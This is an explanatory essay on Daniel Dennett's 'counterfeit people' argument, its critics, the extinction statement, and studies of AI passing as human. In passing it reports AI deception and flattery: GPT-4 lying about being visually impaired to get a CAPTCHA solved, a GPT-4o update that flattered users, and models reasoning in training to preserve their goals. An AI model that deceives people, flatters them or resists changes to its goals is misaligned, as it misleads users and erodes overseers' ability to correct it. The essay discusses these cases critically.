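# Daniel Dennett's "The Problem With Counterfeit People" and AI's threat to trust

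## What does Dennett's essay argue?

*The Problem With Counterfeit People* is an essay by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, published in The Atlantic on 16 May 2023. Dennett argued that AI systems that pass as human, which he called counterfeit people, could destroy the trust on which civilization depends. He wanted governments to outlaw both making them and "passing along" those made by others, much as the law forbids spending forged money. He was thinking mainly of large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own.

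Dennett (1942–2024) taught at Tufts University and was among the best-known philosophers of mind of his time. In books such as *Consciousness Explained*, he argued that a mind is nothing more than the way a brain processes information, so a machine could in principle have one. Few readers expected him to attack AI. In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) called the essay alarmist and out of keeping with Dennett's sunny disposition. Schliesser had been Dennett's student, and Dennett had shown him a draft. Dennett died on 19 April 2024, so his replies to critics all date from the last year of his life.

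### The intentional stance and the Turing test

The argument relies on an idea from *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), which described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can predict from physics that a branch will break when the snow comes. We can predict from design that a match will light when struck. Or we can treat the thing as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them, which Dennett named the intentional stance. His example is a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We can predict that the mouse will go to the cheese without knowing anything about mouse brains, because we assume that it believes the cat is at one hole and the cheese at the other, and that it wants the cheese and not the cat.

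The same approach works for machines. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated to predict from their wiring or their programs, so an opponent did best to work out the most rational move and expect the computer to make it. Dennett thought it was misguided to worry about whether the computer really had beliefs, since the predictions would be the same whatever one called the thing inside. He also thought that a player could adopt or drop the stance at will.

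By 2023 Dennett was less relaxed about that last point. He wrote in the Atlantic essay that the intentional stance is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts" when a thing talks. Schliesser recalls that Dennett had noticed a similar reaction decades earlier in people who met Cog, a laboratory robot. Dennett remarked that a pair of very crude eyes following visitors around the room was enough to make them feel watched by somebody.

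Dennett blames the Turing test for an industry devoted to fooling people. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with something less vague, and he started from a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. The usual modern version is simpler, with a judge trying to tell a machine's conversation from a human's. In both versions, the machine succeeds by deceiving someone.

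Dennett had firsthand experience with programs designed to pass as people. In the 1990s he chaired the committee of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest funded by Hugh Loebner that used a simplified Turing test. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) includes his account of why he resigned. He had proposed that programs first pass some dull technical trials, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or supplying the unstated premise of an argument, before they tried to charm the judges. Loebner refused. Dennett had written that passing the test took "too much Disney and not enough science". He did not object to the Turing test itself, and in his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008) he thought that Turing would be "quite delighted" with what had come of it. His complaint in those years was that the programs relied on tricks that were beneath serious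 researchers, but by 2023 the tricks worked and serious researchers were building the systems.

### From forged money to failed democracy

Dennett opens the essay by arguing that counterfeiting money has been a serious crime from the start, and at times a capital one, because it undermines trust. AI now lets anyone make counterfeit people, he writes, and these pass for real in many of the digital places where people meet. People are "sitting ducks" because they can hardly help treating a fluent talker as a person.

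That leaves two ways of living among counterfeits, both bad. People can stay on guard and probe everyone they talk to online, friends and family included. Dennett grants that reliable ways of exposing fakes may exist for the time being, but he expects the cost to trust to be enormous all the same. Or people can drop their guard, and then whoever runs the systems can play on their fears and talk them into policies and convictions that leave them open to still more manipulation. Some will stop paying attention altogether. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and neither the misinformed nor the passive can give it. (He adds that these systems, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.)

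John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, found all this hard to pin down. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, a post on his own blog, he first tries reading it as a plain analogy: states should punish forgers of money severely, counterfeit people are like counterfeit money, so states should punish their makers severely too. He drops this because Dennett is plainly worried about more than trust. His second attempt runs as follows:

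1. If something risks destroying a foundation of our civilization, specifically democracy or freedom, the law should ban it and severely punish those who create the risk.
2. Making counterfeit people risks destroying both democracy and freedom.
3. So the law should ban the making of counterfeit people and severely punish the makers.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Danaher identifies five ideas behind it. First, counterfeit people exploit the trust that people give to anything with human traits. Second, their spread breeds suspicion, because people can no longer assume that the other party is real. Third, big technology companies control the means of making counterfeit people and can use them to misinform. Fourth, telling real from fake may become so tiring that people disengage. Fifth, a democracy needs engaged citizens. Danaher presents these as a sequence of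 ideas and says explicitly that they do not form a valid deduction.

Dennett describes several things as under threat in the essay, and he never quite settled which of them he was defending. He writes that forged money damages trust in a society. A few lines later, he writes that counterfeit people can destroy "not just economies but human freedom itself". Further on, he writes that they put "our civilization" at risk, and his next sentence is about democracy. In his last interview, with The Spectator in April 2024, he went directly from trust to civilisation, saying that without new rules people will lose the capacity for trust, "and that could be the end of civilisation".

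The slide from one harm to another would not matter if each led to the next, but two of them conflict. Someone who doubts every stranger online may be lonely and slow to do business, but is also hard to manipulate, because manipulation requires trust. Both harms could still occur together if suspicion wore people out until they became credulous again or stopped caring, or if different people suffered different harms. But these are predictions about psychology, and the comparison with money does not support them.

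Schliesser doubts that counterfeit money, which Dennett compares to counterfeit people, did societies much harm. He argues that it harmed sovereigns, who needed control of the currency to levy taxes and pay their servants, and that states stopped hanging forgers in the nineteenth century as power passed to parliaments. Where gold and silver were scarce, forged money even helped trade. Tim Worstall, commenting under Schliesser's post, distinguished two kinds of forgery. Passing off base metal as gold destroys confidence in coins generally, while striking good gold coins without the king's permission only deprives the king of his fee. These objections damage Dennett's history more than his argument, which relies on the base-metal kind, and that kind did breed suspicion.

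Schliesser also rejects the premise about consent. He argues that large democracies have never depended on informed consent, but instead rely on parties, a press, interest groups and officials to make up for what voters do not know. This is surely right as a description of democracy. But parties and the press are made up of people who increasingly talk to one another online, so counterfeit people could influence these institutions as well as voters.

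Danaher's objection is harder to answer. He doubts that AI's threat to freedom has much to do with its resemblance to people. A system that only decides which posts people see can influence them without posing as a person, and a ban on counterfeit people would not cover it. He also suspects that educated critics of AI fear for their own status, since several early studies found that chatbots helped the least skilled workers most. He concedes that this guess about motives does not answer the worry about manipulation.

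### What counts as counterfeit?

Dennett wanted to create a new crime but was vague about what it would be. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who had spent weeks goading him about this on Twitter, made the complaint at length in *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* (Splice Today, 2024). He asked whether Dennett meant ChatGPT, Siri, video game characters or even Sartwell's cat. Dennett replied in two irritated emails that Sartwell was misrepresenting him, but didn't explain how. In the second, he wrote, "I always try hard to make myself understood; sometimes I fail". He also speculated more than once on Twitter that Sartwell was a chatbot.

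The complaint is about half fair. Dennett's phrase "who can pass for real" excludes the cat and the robot vacuum cleaner that Sartwell also brings up. But it does not settle what to do about a chatbot that talks exactly like a person and admits to being a chatbot. That case matters most because most of the chatbots people use are like this.

On a lenient reading, such a system is not a counterfeit. Dennett's remedy supports this reading. He wanted AI output to carry a hidden mark so that phones and computers could warn their owners that it was fake, and labelling a system would make little sense if its very existence were the crime. At a talk he gave to a US Air Force laboratory, a listener asked whether he meant only passing off language models as people, or any artificial human at all. According to the summary in Schmidt (2024), *Dr. Daniel Dennett*, he replied that the key is that nobody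 mistakes the AI for a human. His example in the Spectator interview also involved deception, with a fake Dennett on a video call and an interviewer who did not realise it was fake.

But Dennett also came to call making AI more human a "mark of shame", a criticism that doesn't depend on whether the AI is labelled. On this stricter reading, imitating a person is wrong even if nobody is fooled. This reading fits better with his view of human psychology. If even experts, who know they are dealing with a machine, can hardly resist treating something that talks as a person, then a label will not remove the temptation.

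The lenient and strict readings of the essay lead to opposite conclusions about DigiDan, a chatbot that Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel built from a language model and Dennett's own writings. They put ten philosophical questions to both DigiDan and Dennett, then asked experts on Dennett to tell the answers apart. The experts did better than chance but were still sometimes fooled. Danaher, going by Dennett's memoir, thinks the episode may have helped prompt the essay. On the lenient reading, there was nothing wrong with DigiDan, because the experts knew that a machine had written some of the answers. On the strict reading, its makers, whom Dennett had helped, should have been ashamed of themselves.

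Which reading is better depends on which harm one is considering. A label that works protects trust, because people can assume that anyone without one is human. It does much less to prevent manipulation, because people can grow attached to an AI and take its advice even when they know what it is.

### The charge of inconsistency

Within days, philosophers raised a different objection. On Dennett's account, if treating a system as a believer works, there is no further question whether it really believes, so it is unclear what would make an artificial person a fake. One commenter on *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, imagined a reader of Dennett's earlier books replying that it is *useful* for them to treat these counterfeits as if they were real.

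Noetic Engines' 2023 blog post *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* uses Dennett's own views on consciousness against his essay. Dennett had spent decades attacking the idea of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that match a conscious human in every observable way but have no experience. He thought the idea incoherent because nothing would distinguish such a being from a conscious human. The post describes giving Dennett's essay and his old paper on zombies to Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 and asking for comment. Claude 2 sided with the old paper. It argued that an AI that matched a human in conversation, emotion and relationships would be no more a fake than the human, and that Dennett, given his view of zombies, should say so.

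David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave the fullest reply in the Daily Nous thread. He pointed out that the intentional stance fits humans very well, thermostats hardly at all, and chatbots somewhere in between. Treating ChatGPT as having beliefs helps somewhat, "but it gives out pretty quickly". The stance is also only part of Dennett's theory. He holds that consciousness depends on what goes on among the parts of a brain, so two systems might be equally easy to predict from their beliefs and desires while only one of them was conscious. The two could not behave identically in every detail, so his theory still rules out zombies, which would behave exactly like conscious beings without being conscious. A chatbot that fools someone for an hour is far from matching a human in every observable respect.

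Wallace, Danaher and the philosopher Farhan Lakhany all also pointed out that having beliefs is not the same as being a person. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Dennett counted dogs, chess computers and even a potted ivy growing towards the light as things that one can usefully treat as having beliefs and desires, but he called none of them persons. In his account, a person must also be able to take this intentional stance towards others, communicate in words, and be conscious in a special way that lets it give reasons for what it does and be argued out of doing it.

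For the last of these Dennett drew on Harry Frankfurt, who held that persons have desires about their desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and also wish the craving would go away, while an animal, on Frankfurt's view, has only the craving. After the Atlantic essay, the philosopher Tim Sommers put the charge of inconsistency to Dennett, who answered that language models are not persons, however well they talk, because they lack such higher-order desires. The Noetic Engines post's author had also written to Dennett, and came away thinking that he allowed for things that are conscious but not persons.

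The charge is logically mistaken, for the models of 2026 as much as for those of 2023, because having beliefs isn't enough to make a model a person, however capable it is. Some replies to the charge have held up less well than others. Wallace's remark that the intentional stance quickly stops working was true of ChatGPT when he made it. But current models keep to a goal through long stretches of work, and the practical way to predict what one will do next is to ask what it is trying to get done.

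Dennett's answer to Sommers is shakier than it looks, judged by his own standards. In 1976 he treated it as an empirical question which creatures have higher-order desires, to be settled by whether anyone needs to ascribe such desires to predict the creature's behaviour. He described acting on a desire about a desire as working on oneself as one would on another person, with arguments, threats and bribes. Language models write fluently about what they would like to want, which proves little. But since late 2024 safety researchers have also reported models that reason during training about how to keep their present goals from changing, which at least outwardly resembles the higher-order desires Frankfurt described. Dennett also warned that any threshold for personhood is arbitrary, because humans only approximate the ideal. He opened the 1976 paper by teasing readers who minded being called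 "probably" human. Taking offence, he wrote, was a sort of racism, since what matters is being a person rather than belonging to a species.

A law against counterfeit people does not require settling whether AI systems have minds. Worstall's second forger strikes coins of good gold without permission. His coin holds as much gold as the king's, but it is still counterfeit because the stamp gives a false origin. In the same way, "counterfeit" would describe only an AI system's claim to be human. Danaher makes the related point that even if AI systems were the equals of human persons in every way that matters, whoever commanded an army of them could still use it to manipulate everyone else.

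## Did the essay turn attention away from superintelligence?

Dennett's essay never mentions superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. But he had been calling it a distraction since 2015 and would have been glad to turn attention away from it. He had little success. Two weeks after the essay came out, Dennett and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction.

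### Clueless machines

The Singularity is the supposed moment when AI surpasses its makers and takes over the world. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, Dennett (2015) thought the idea resembled a tall tale, with some scientific plausibility and an ending that makes people shudder. Worse, he thought, it drew attention from a much closer disaster that needed no further breakthroughs, since people were already handing control of their affairs to machines that could not think.

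Each step in that direction makes sense by itself. A calculator is faster than doing long sums by hand, and a doctor who overrules a provably better diagnostic system risks a malpractice suit. But people overestimate how much such machines understand and let their own skills decline. Dennett concluded that the real danger was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

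Four years later, in his Wired essay *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) put the point as a slogan: we are making tools, not colleagues. He had once challenged his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. The difficulty is that a robot has nothing to lose. Locking it up would barely inconvenience it, and taking it apart would not kill it if someone kept a backup, so nobody has reason to believe its promises. Dennett therefore called human-like touches that make a tool seem like a responsible colleague "false advertising".

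Dennett wanted the law to hold people accountable for encouraging more trust in AI than it deserved. He also wanted operators of powerful systems to need a licence, like pharmacists and crane drivers. To earn one, they would take a reversed Turing test, which the human judge would pass only by finding the system's weak spots. He admitted that this would train people in an "ugly talent", since refusing to treat an apparent person as a person resembles racism.

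Dennett's 2019 Wired article already contains much of the 2023 essay, including legal liability and the worry about forgeries, which in 2019 concerned audio and video recordings. By 2023 his main concern had shifted from people trusting a tool's advice too much to the tool posing as a person. In both pieces he treats superintelligence as a distraction. He wrote in Wired that living with the new systems would be hard enough "without distracting ourselves with fantasies about the Singularity".

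Dennett never thought superintelligence impossible. In a debate with the philosopher David Chalmers, published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), he compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which engineers could build but which would be foolish and too expensive. He feared that, long before anyone reached superintelligence, people would depend so heavily on lesser machines that society would become brittle.

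Chalmers had a good reply. A human has to act on a tool's advice, and there are strong incentives to remove the human. Tesla's cars had already gone from showing drivers a route to following it themselves, within limits. Armies and stock traders would also remove the human, because people are slow. And once an AI was better than people at designing AI, it could design a successor better than itself, and that successor could do the same.

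Dennett answered that we don't *want* machines with that much autonomy, but Chalmers had predicted what people would do, not what they ought to do. So far Chalmers has been right, since AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. His estimate that superintelligence was more than fifty years away now looks much too cautious, and "clueless" is no longer a fair word for the machines. Dennett's advice to worry first about dependence made most sense when the two problems seemed decades apart. He still held that view when he responded "forget about that!" to talk of superintelligence in a BBC interview in December 2023.

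### Feral software

Dennett gave his own account of how people could lose control of AI in Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, an interview from later in 2023. Computers copy software almost perfectly, and new versions appear very fast. He argued that accurate copying plus mutation produces evolution, which can get out of hand. On this account, nobody has to intend the harm, and the software does not have to be very intelligent.

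Dennett extended Darwin's observation that the key to domesticating a species is controlling its reproduction. Farmers decide which pigs breed, but nobody does so for rats, pigeons or bedbugs, which biologists call synanthropic because they have evolved to live well alongside humans. Feral animals are domesticated ones that have escaped human control, and they can do great damage. "Feral synanthropic software has arrived," Dennett told his interviewer. He linked this to the writer Susan Blackmore's long-standing argument that memes, the units of culture that spread by copying, might one day spread from machine to machine without passing through a human mind.

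His evidence for this was poor. He retold a story in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 realised that it was being tested, evaded control and went out on the web. There it got a human to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, by claiming to be visually impaired. GPT-4 did tell that lie, but it hadn't escaped. Researchers had set it the task and carried out its instructions on the web. The episode is a good example of a counterfeit person, but it has nothing to do with evolution.

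Tim Sommers, the philosopher who had pressed Dennett on higher-order desires, objected that memes do not literally evolve. The objection has some force, because people often improve an idea on purpose as they pass it on, whereas genes mutate blindly. It is weaker against software, which is copied exactly. But besides copying and mutation, natural selection requires that some variants outlast others because of how they differ, and Dennett did not tell Tufts Now what would do the selecting. Human attention is an obvious candidate, since people might keep and copy the versions that held it best, perhaps through flattery or fear. With the best-known chatbots, however, a company decides which versions last, so they count as domesticated by Darwin's test.

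Several events since Dennett's death help to test the idea. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version grossly flattered users, partly because its training gave weight to their thumbs-up ratings. In effect, users' approval helped select for a manipulative trait that nobody had asked for. But OpenAI noticed the problem and withdrew the update within days.

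In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users who had grown attached to the old model protested, some of them as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Users' fondness for the model kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026, when OpenAI retired it despite another campaign.

The third case fits best. In September 2025 Adele Lopez described on the online forum LessWrong how chatbots had taken on mystical personas and encouraged their users to post prompts online that could bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. The text was spreading from chat to chat and changing along the way, and no company had chosen it. Each copy still needed a person willing to post it and a model that would respond to it, and we can't tell from posts on public forums how common this was.

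Dennett was therefore right that manipulative software can arise without a manipulator. The word "feral" is too strong for models that run on a company's own computers, because the company can still switch them off. It fits better when developers publish a model for anyone to download, since they cannot recall the copies.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its warning that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dennett signed too, and his name comes directly after Chalmers's in the list under the Center's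 *Statement on AI Risk*.

Chalmers's signature fits what he had said in 2019, but Dennett's is odd. He had just published an essay attacking OpenAI and Google, and now he was signing alongside their executives in support of what looked like the alarm he had spent years calling a distraction.

The two positions are only just compatible. The statement doesn't mention superintelligence, so someone who thought AI might destroy humanity by another route could sign it honestly. Dennett had already made a similar comparison in a magazine interview in early March 2023, when he said he wanted the makers of language models to take the danger as seriously as atomic physicists had taken nuclear war. He may have read the statement mainly as a call for that kind of seriousness. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who also signed, did read it that way. He later explained on his blog that he had focused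 on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction".

But extinction is a much stronger claim than anything in Dennett's essay. Civilizations have collapsed before and left many survivors. Dennett never explained how a loss of trust would kill everyone, although a society that no longer believes any testimony could conceivably fail to cope with a plague or a nuclear crisis. His "forget about that!" came seven months after he signed, so the signature does not mark a change of mind. It most likely lent a famous sceptic's name to the concern he wanted people to drop.

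### Who first compared fake people with fake money?

Many people encountered the essay's comparison of counterfeit people to forged money through Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*. Schliesser thought Dennett was amplifying worries Harari had already expressed in The Economist, so it is unclear who borrowed from whom.

Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* dates Harari's article to 28 April 2023, eighteen days before Dennett's essay. The Israeli site Ynetnews republished the article, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. In it, Harari warned that AI could form intimate relationships with people and use those relationships to change votes and opinions. He said it is pointless to argue with a bot, because it will not change its mind but can learn exactly how to change yours. The first regulation he proposed would force AI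 to disclose that it is AI. He discussed money as an example of something whose value rests on stories, but did not mention forgery.

Dennett had already made that comparison in his early March interview, some eight weeks before Harari's article. Harari took it up in Lisbon, in a talk that its host, Fundação Francisco Manuel dos Santos, dates to 19 May, three days after the Atlantic essay. According to an account by CFHU, a Canadian group that supports his university, he wanted governments to make it illegal to counterfeit humans, as they had with money. In a passage from his book *Nexus* (2024), reproduced on Goodreads, he credits Dennett with suggesting that governments should outlaw fake humans as decisively as fake money. So the comparison seems to be Dennett's. The wider idea is older, since the legal scholar Frank Pasquale had proposed a rule against counterfeiting humanity in 2020.

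Harari's most quoted version came in July 2023 at a United Nations summit in Geneva. Mollman (2023), in *Tech execs should face ‘20 years in jail’ for letting A.I. bots*, reported the penalty he proposed for anyone who fakes people or allows fake people on their platform: "maybe we don't execute you, but you go to 20 years in jail". He thought this threat would soon lead technology companies to find ways to keep the fakes out. He wanted to criminalize passing a bot off as a person, but not making human-like bots. He would welcome an AI doctor, for example, as long as patients knew what it was. His proposal therefore matches the lenient reading of Dennett's.

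### Did the subject change?

Some journalists presented Harari's warning as an alternative to talk of extinction. Vanham and Gordon (2023) wrote in *‘Sapiens’ author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust* that he had pointed to fake people "rather than warning broadly" about extinction. In another talk, *AI and the Future of Humanity*, Harari had argued that AI needs neither consciousness nor a body to threaten civilization, which sounds much like Dennett.

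But Harari, Dennett's best-known ally, spread Dennett's idea while also worrying about runaway AI. In a conversation with Bengio at a Montreal conference on 24 May 2023, he called AI "an existential risk for humanity" and asked for rules against counterfeiting humans, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future*. Both men had signed an open letter calling for a pause on the most powerful models. In September, Fortune (2023) covered another of Harari's talks, in which his proposals included a ban on AI posing as human and a tax on large AI investments to pay for regulation.

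On 10 June, less than a month after the essay appeared, Schliesser had written that neither Dennett nor Harari, despite their fame, had really reshaped the public discussion, because they were competing with fear of extinction. He thought that fear "a lot more far-fetched" than the fall of civilization, but it was scarier and had richer and more powerful interests behind it. This was the early impression of one observer, who had commented on Dennett's draft and wanted his warning to succeed, but it was probably right about the summer of 2023. That August the computer scientist Philip Wadler quoted Dennett approvingly on his blog and asked whether anyone was campaigning for the kind of law Dennett wanted.

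Attention is also not a fixed quantity, so a reader alarmed by counterfeit people may well become more worried about superintelligence too. Dennett's signature and Harari's speeches both suggest that the two fears reinforce each other. Little in what the essay's admirers did afterward suggests that it drew them away from superintelligence.

Danaher suggests in Philosophical Disquisitions that talk of counterfeit people may instead distract from who gains and who loses money from AI, because personhood is a sexier subject. He also suspects that educated critics are protecting their own position. He cautions, though, that the early studies in which chatbots helped the least skilled workers most may not hold up, that AI may end up replacing everyone, and that the companies that own it are likely to gain the most.

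Dennett did treat economic questions as less urgent, telling Tufts Now that the most pressing problem was the destruction of trust, not the loss of jobs. But Danaher's theory is a weak explanation of his motives. Dennett had retired in 2022, and he was complaining about machines that pretend to be human long before anyone measured what chatbots do for office workers. In 2015 he had also foreseen that AI might take over the work of educated people, and he sounded quite calm about it. He wrote that handmade law and even science might end up in a niche next to artisanal pottery.

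## Can AI pass for human, and has trust suffered?

Dennett warns that AI systems can pass as people and that trust suffers as a result. The evidence that they can pass has become very strong since 2023, but it does not show that trust suffers, because people who cannot spot fakes may go on trusting one another as before.

### From DigiDan to the Turing test

One early test used DigiDan, a counterfeit of Dennett that was a version of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes the experiment. For each of ten questions, judges had to pick Dennett's answer from a set that included four of DigiDan's, so a random guess had a 20% chance of being right.

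The 25 experts on Dennett's work averaged 5.1 out of ten, according to Vice's 2022 article *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues had expected at least eight. The experts had the most trouble with the question of whether people could build a robot with beliefs and desires, a subject Dennett had written about for decades. Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog did almost as well, averaging 4.8. People recruited through a paid research site answered only five questions and averaged 1.2, about what they would get by guessing.

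Dennett thought most of DigiDan's answers were "pretty good" and a few were nonsense, though the system did not have to hold a conversation. He was already telling Vice that some uses of such systems should be illegal.

A Turing test is harder for the machine because the judge can ask anything. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 284 people, some of whom were UC San Diego students and the rest paid online participants. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. In a later experiment with 205 new participants, every conversation lasted fifteen minutes.

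| AI system | Minutes | Told to play a persona? | Judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5 | yes | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | 5 | no | 36% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | 5 | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | 5 | no | 38% |
| ELIZA (1960s chatbot) | 5 | no | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 15 | yes | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | 15 | yes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 | no | 17% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person far more often than the 50% expected from guessing. They usually caught ELIZA, a chatbot that follows a few simple rules, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the result. The persona was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The models did much worse without it, even though they were told that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human.

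These results suggest that making a counterfeit person required someone who wanted one and knew how to ask for it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so. This no longer looks right. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that human participants received and let it write its own role instructions, adding only a rule about the length of its answers.

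The researchers had expected the model to fail because the test was in Finnish. Finnish has far less text to learn from than English, and its everyday form differs markedly from the written one. In games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes, 17 judges identified the human, 16 chose the AI and three could not decide. With only 36 judges, the study could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, which misled them more often than it helped.

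Experience with chatbots did not reliably help Jones and Bergen's judges tell AI from humans. The judges who did best typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore all previous instructions. Having more text to judge does not always help either. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), AI wrote whole discussions among several invented users, and the longer ones were not clearly easier to identify as AI-written.

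AI-written text still contains clues that people miss. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 people pairs of short written answers, one by a human and one by a model. On a scale where zero means guessing, people's ability to pick the human's answer fell from 1.10 against GPT-4 to 0.27 against GPT-5. When GPT-5 was the judge, it scored about 2 on the same task. It made good use of punctuation and typing errors, which people gave little weight to.

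Software can also do better than people at telling humans from chatbots in conversation. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The commercial detector GPTZero identified the human in 89% of pairs, compared with 55% for the original judges. It did badly only on ELIZA, whose crude replies do not resemble a language model's. However, the detectors were newer than the chatbots and may have been trained on their output.

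### Voices and faces

Whether AI can pass for human in speech is less settled. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test with spoken dialogue, human judges were right about 73% of the time. Copying a particular person's voice is easier than keeping up a conversation in it. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, the typical listener took a clone and the original for the same speaker in 83% of pairs, but made that mistake with only 11% of pairs of different people who sounded alike. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones made from only about four minutes of recordings per speaker could sound as real as human voices.

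AI-generated still pictures of faces can seem more real than photographs. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), ordinary participants spotted only about 30% of the AI faces, and even people with exceptional memories for faces spotted only 41%. Five minutes of training on telltale flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, brought people above chance. The benefit of this training may not last, since the faces came from an image generator with known flaws.

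Video with sound has been harder to fake. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), 31 hearing participants sorted real clips from fake ones with 88% accuracy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to detect. This offers only limited protection, because scammers can choose to use phone calls, which require faking only a voice.

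### When a judgement tells you nothing

Jones told UC San Diego that people should be "much less confident" that the strangers they meet online are human. The right level of confidence depends on how many of those strangers are AIs.

Suppose judges call 70% of real people human, and 70% of AIs too. If 50 of 1,000 strangers are AIs, the judges will classify as human 665 of the 950 people and 35 of the 50 AIs. So 95% of the strangers they call human are human, which is how confident they could have been before talking to anyone. If half the strangers are AIs, the judges will call 350 people and 350 AIs human, and their confidence falls to 50%.

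More generally, let *h* be the fraction of people whom judges call human, *a* the fraction of AIs whom they call human, and *f* the fraction of strangers who are AIs. The chance that someone judged human really is human equals

*h*(1 − *f*) / [*h*(1 − *f*) + *af*]

When *h* and *a* are equal, this reduces to 1 − *f*, the share of real people.

If 5% of strangers are fake, taking strangers at their word works well enough for small talk, but not for sending them money. If 50% are fake, it hardly works for anything. Because people act on how common they believe fakes are, rumours that bots are widespread could reduce trust about as much as bots actually being widespread.

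### Has trust fallen?

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Unlike the judges in a Turing test, the forum's users did not know that an AI was present. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and in some of them the AI posed as a rape victim or as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds at three to six times the usual human rate, and that no user had said they suspected AI wrote them. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish.

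This is good evidence that AI can pass for human outside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because the human comments used for comparison came from whoever happened to post. The only evidence about trust is that the forum's users were angry, since nobody measured how much they trusted one another before and after.

Online surveys have a similar weakness. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive or automated answers, at a cost of about five cents per completed survey. He calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election. The study shows that this kind of manipulation is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. Online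 surveys about trust could be distorted in the same way.

Official fraud figures record losses, but seldom whether AI was involved. Americans reported losing $1.2 billion to impostor scams in 2020, $2.6 billion in 2022 and $2.95 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Most of the increase therefore came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Individual cases can show that AI caused a loss, though not that it has made fraud more common. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with an AI-generated fake of the company's chief financial officer.

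The most direct evidence on suspicion comes from a game in which players heard clips of speech and judged whether each was real or fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compares 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players with results from the same game in 2021. Players recognised fakes about as well as before (71%, against 73% in 2021), but they recognised real speech only 64% of the time, down from 73%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real voices.

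Their numbers support a milder conclusion. If half the clips were fake, as planned, players answered "fake" about 50% of the time in 2021 and 54% in 2026, a small move towards suspicion. Overall accuracy also fell, from 73% to 69%, as one would expect when the fakes improve. The clips also differed between the two years, and the players were volunteers who had come to a website to look for fakes.

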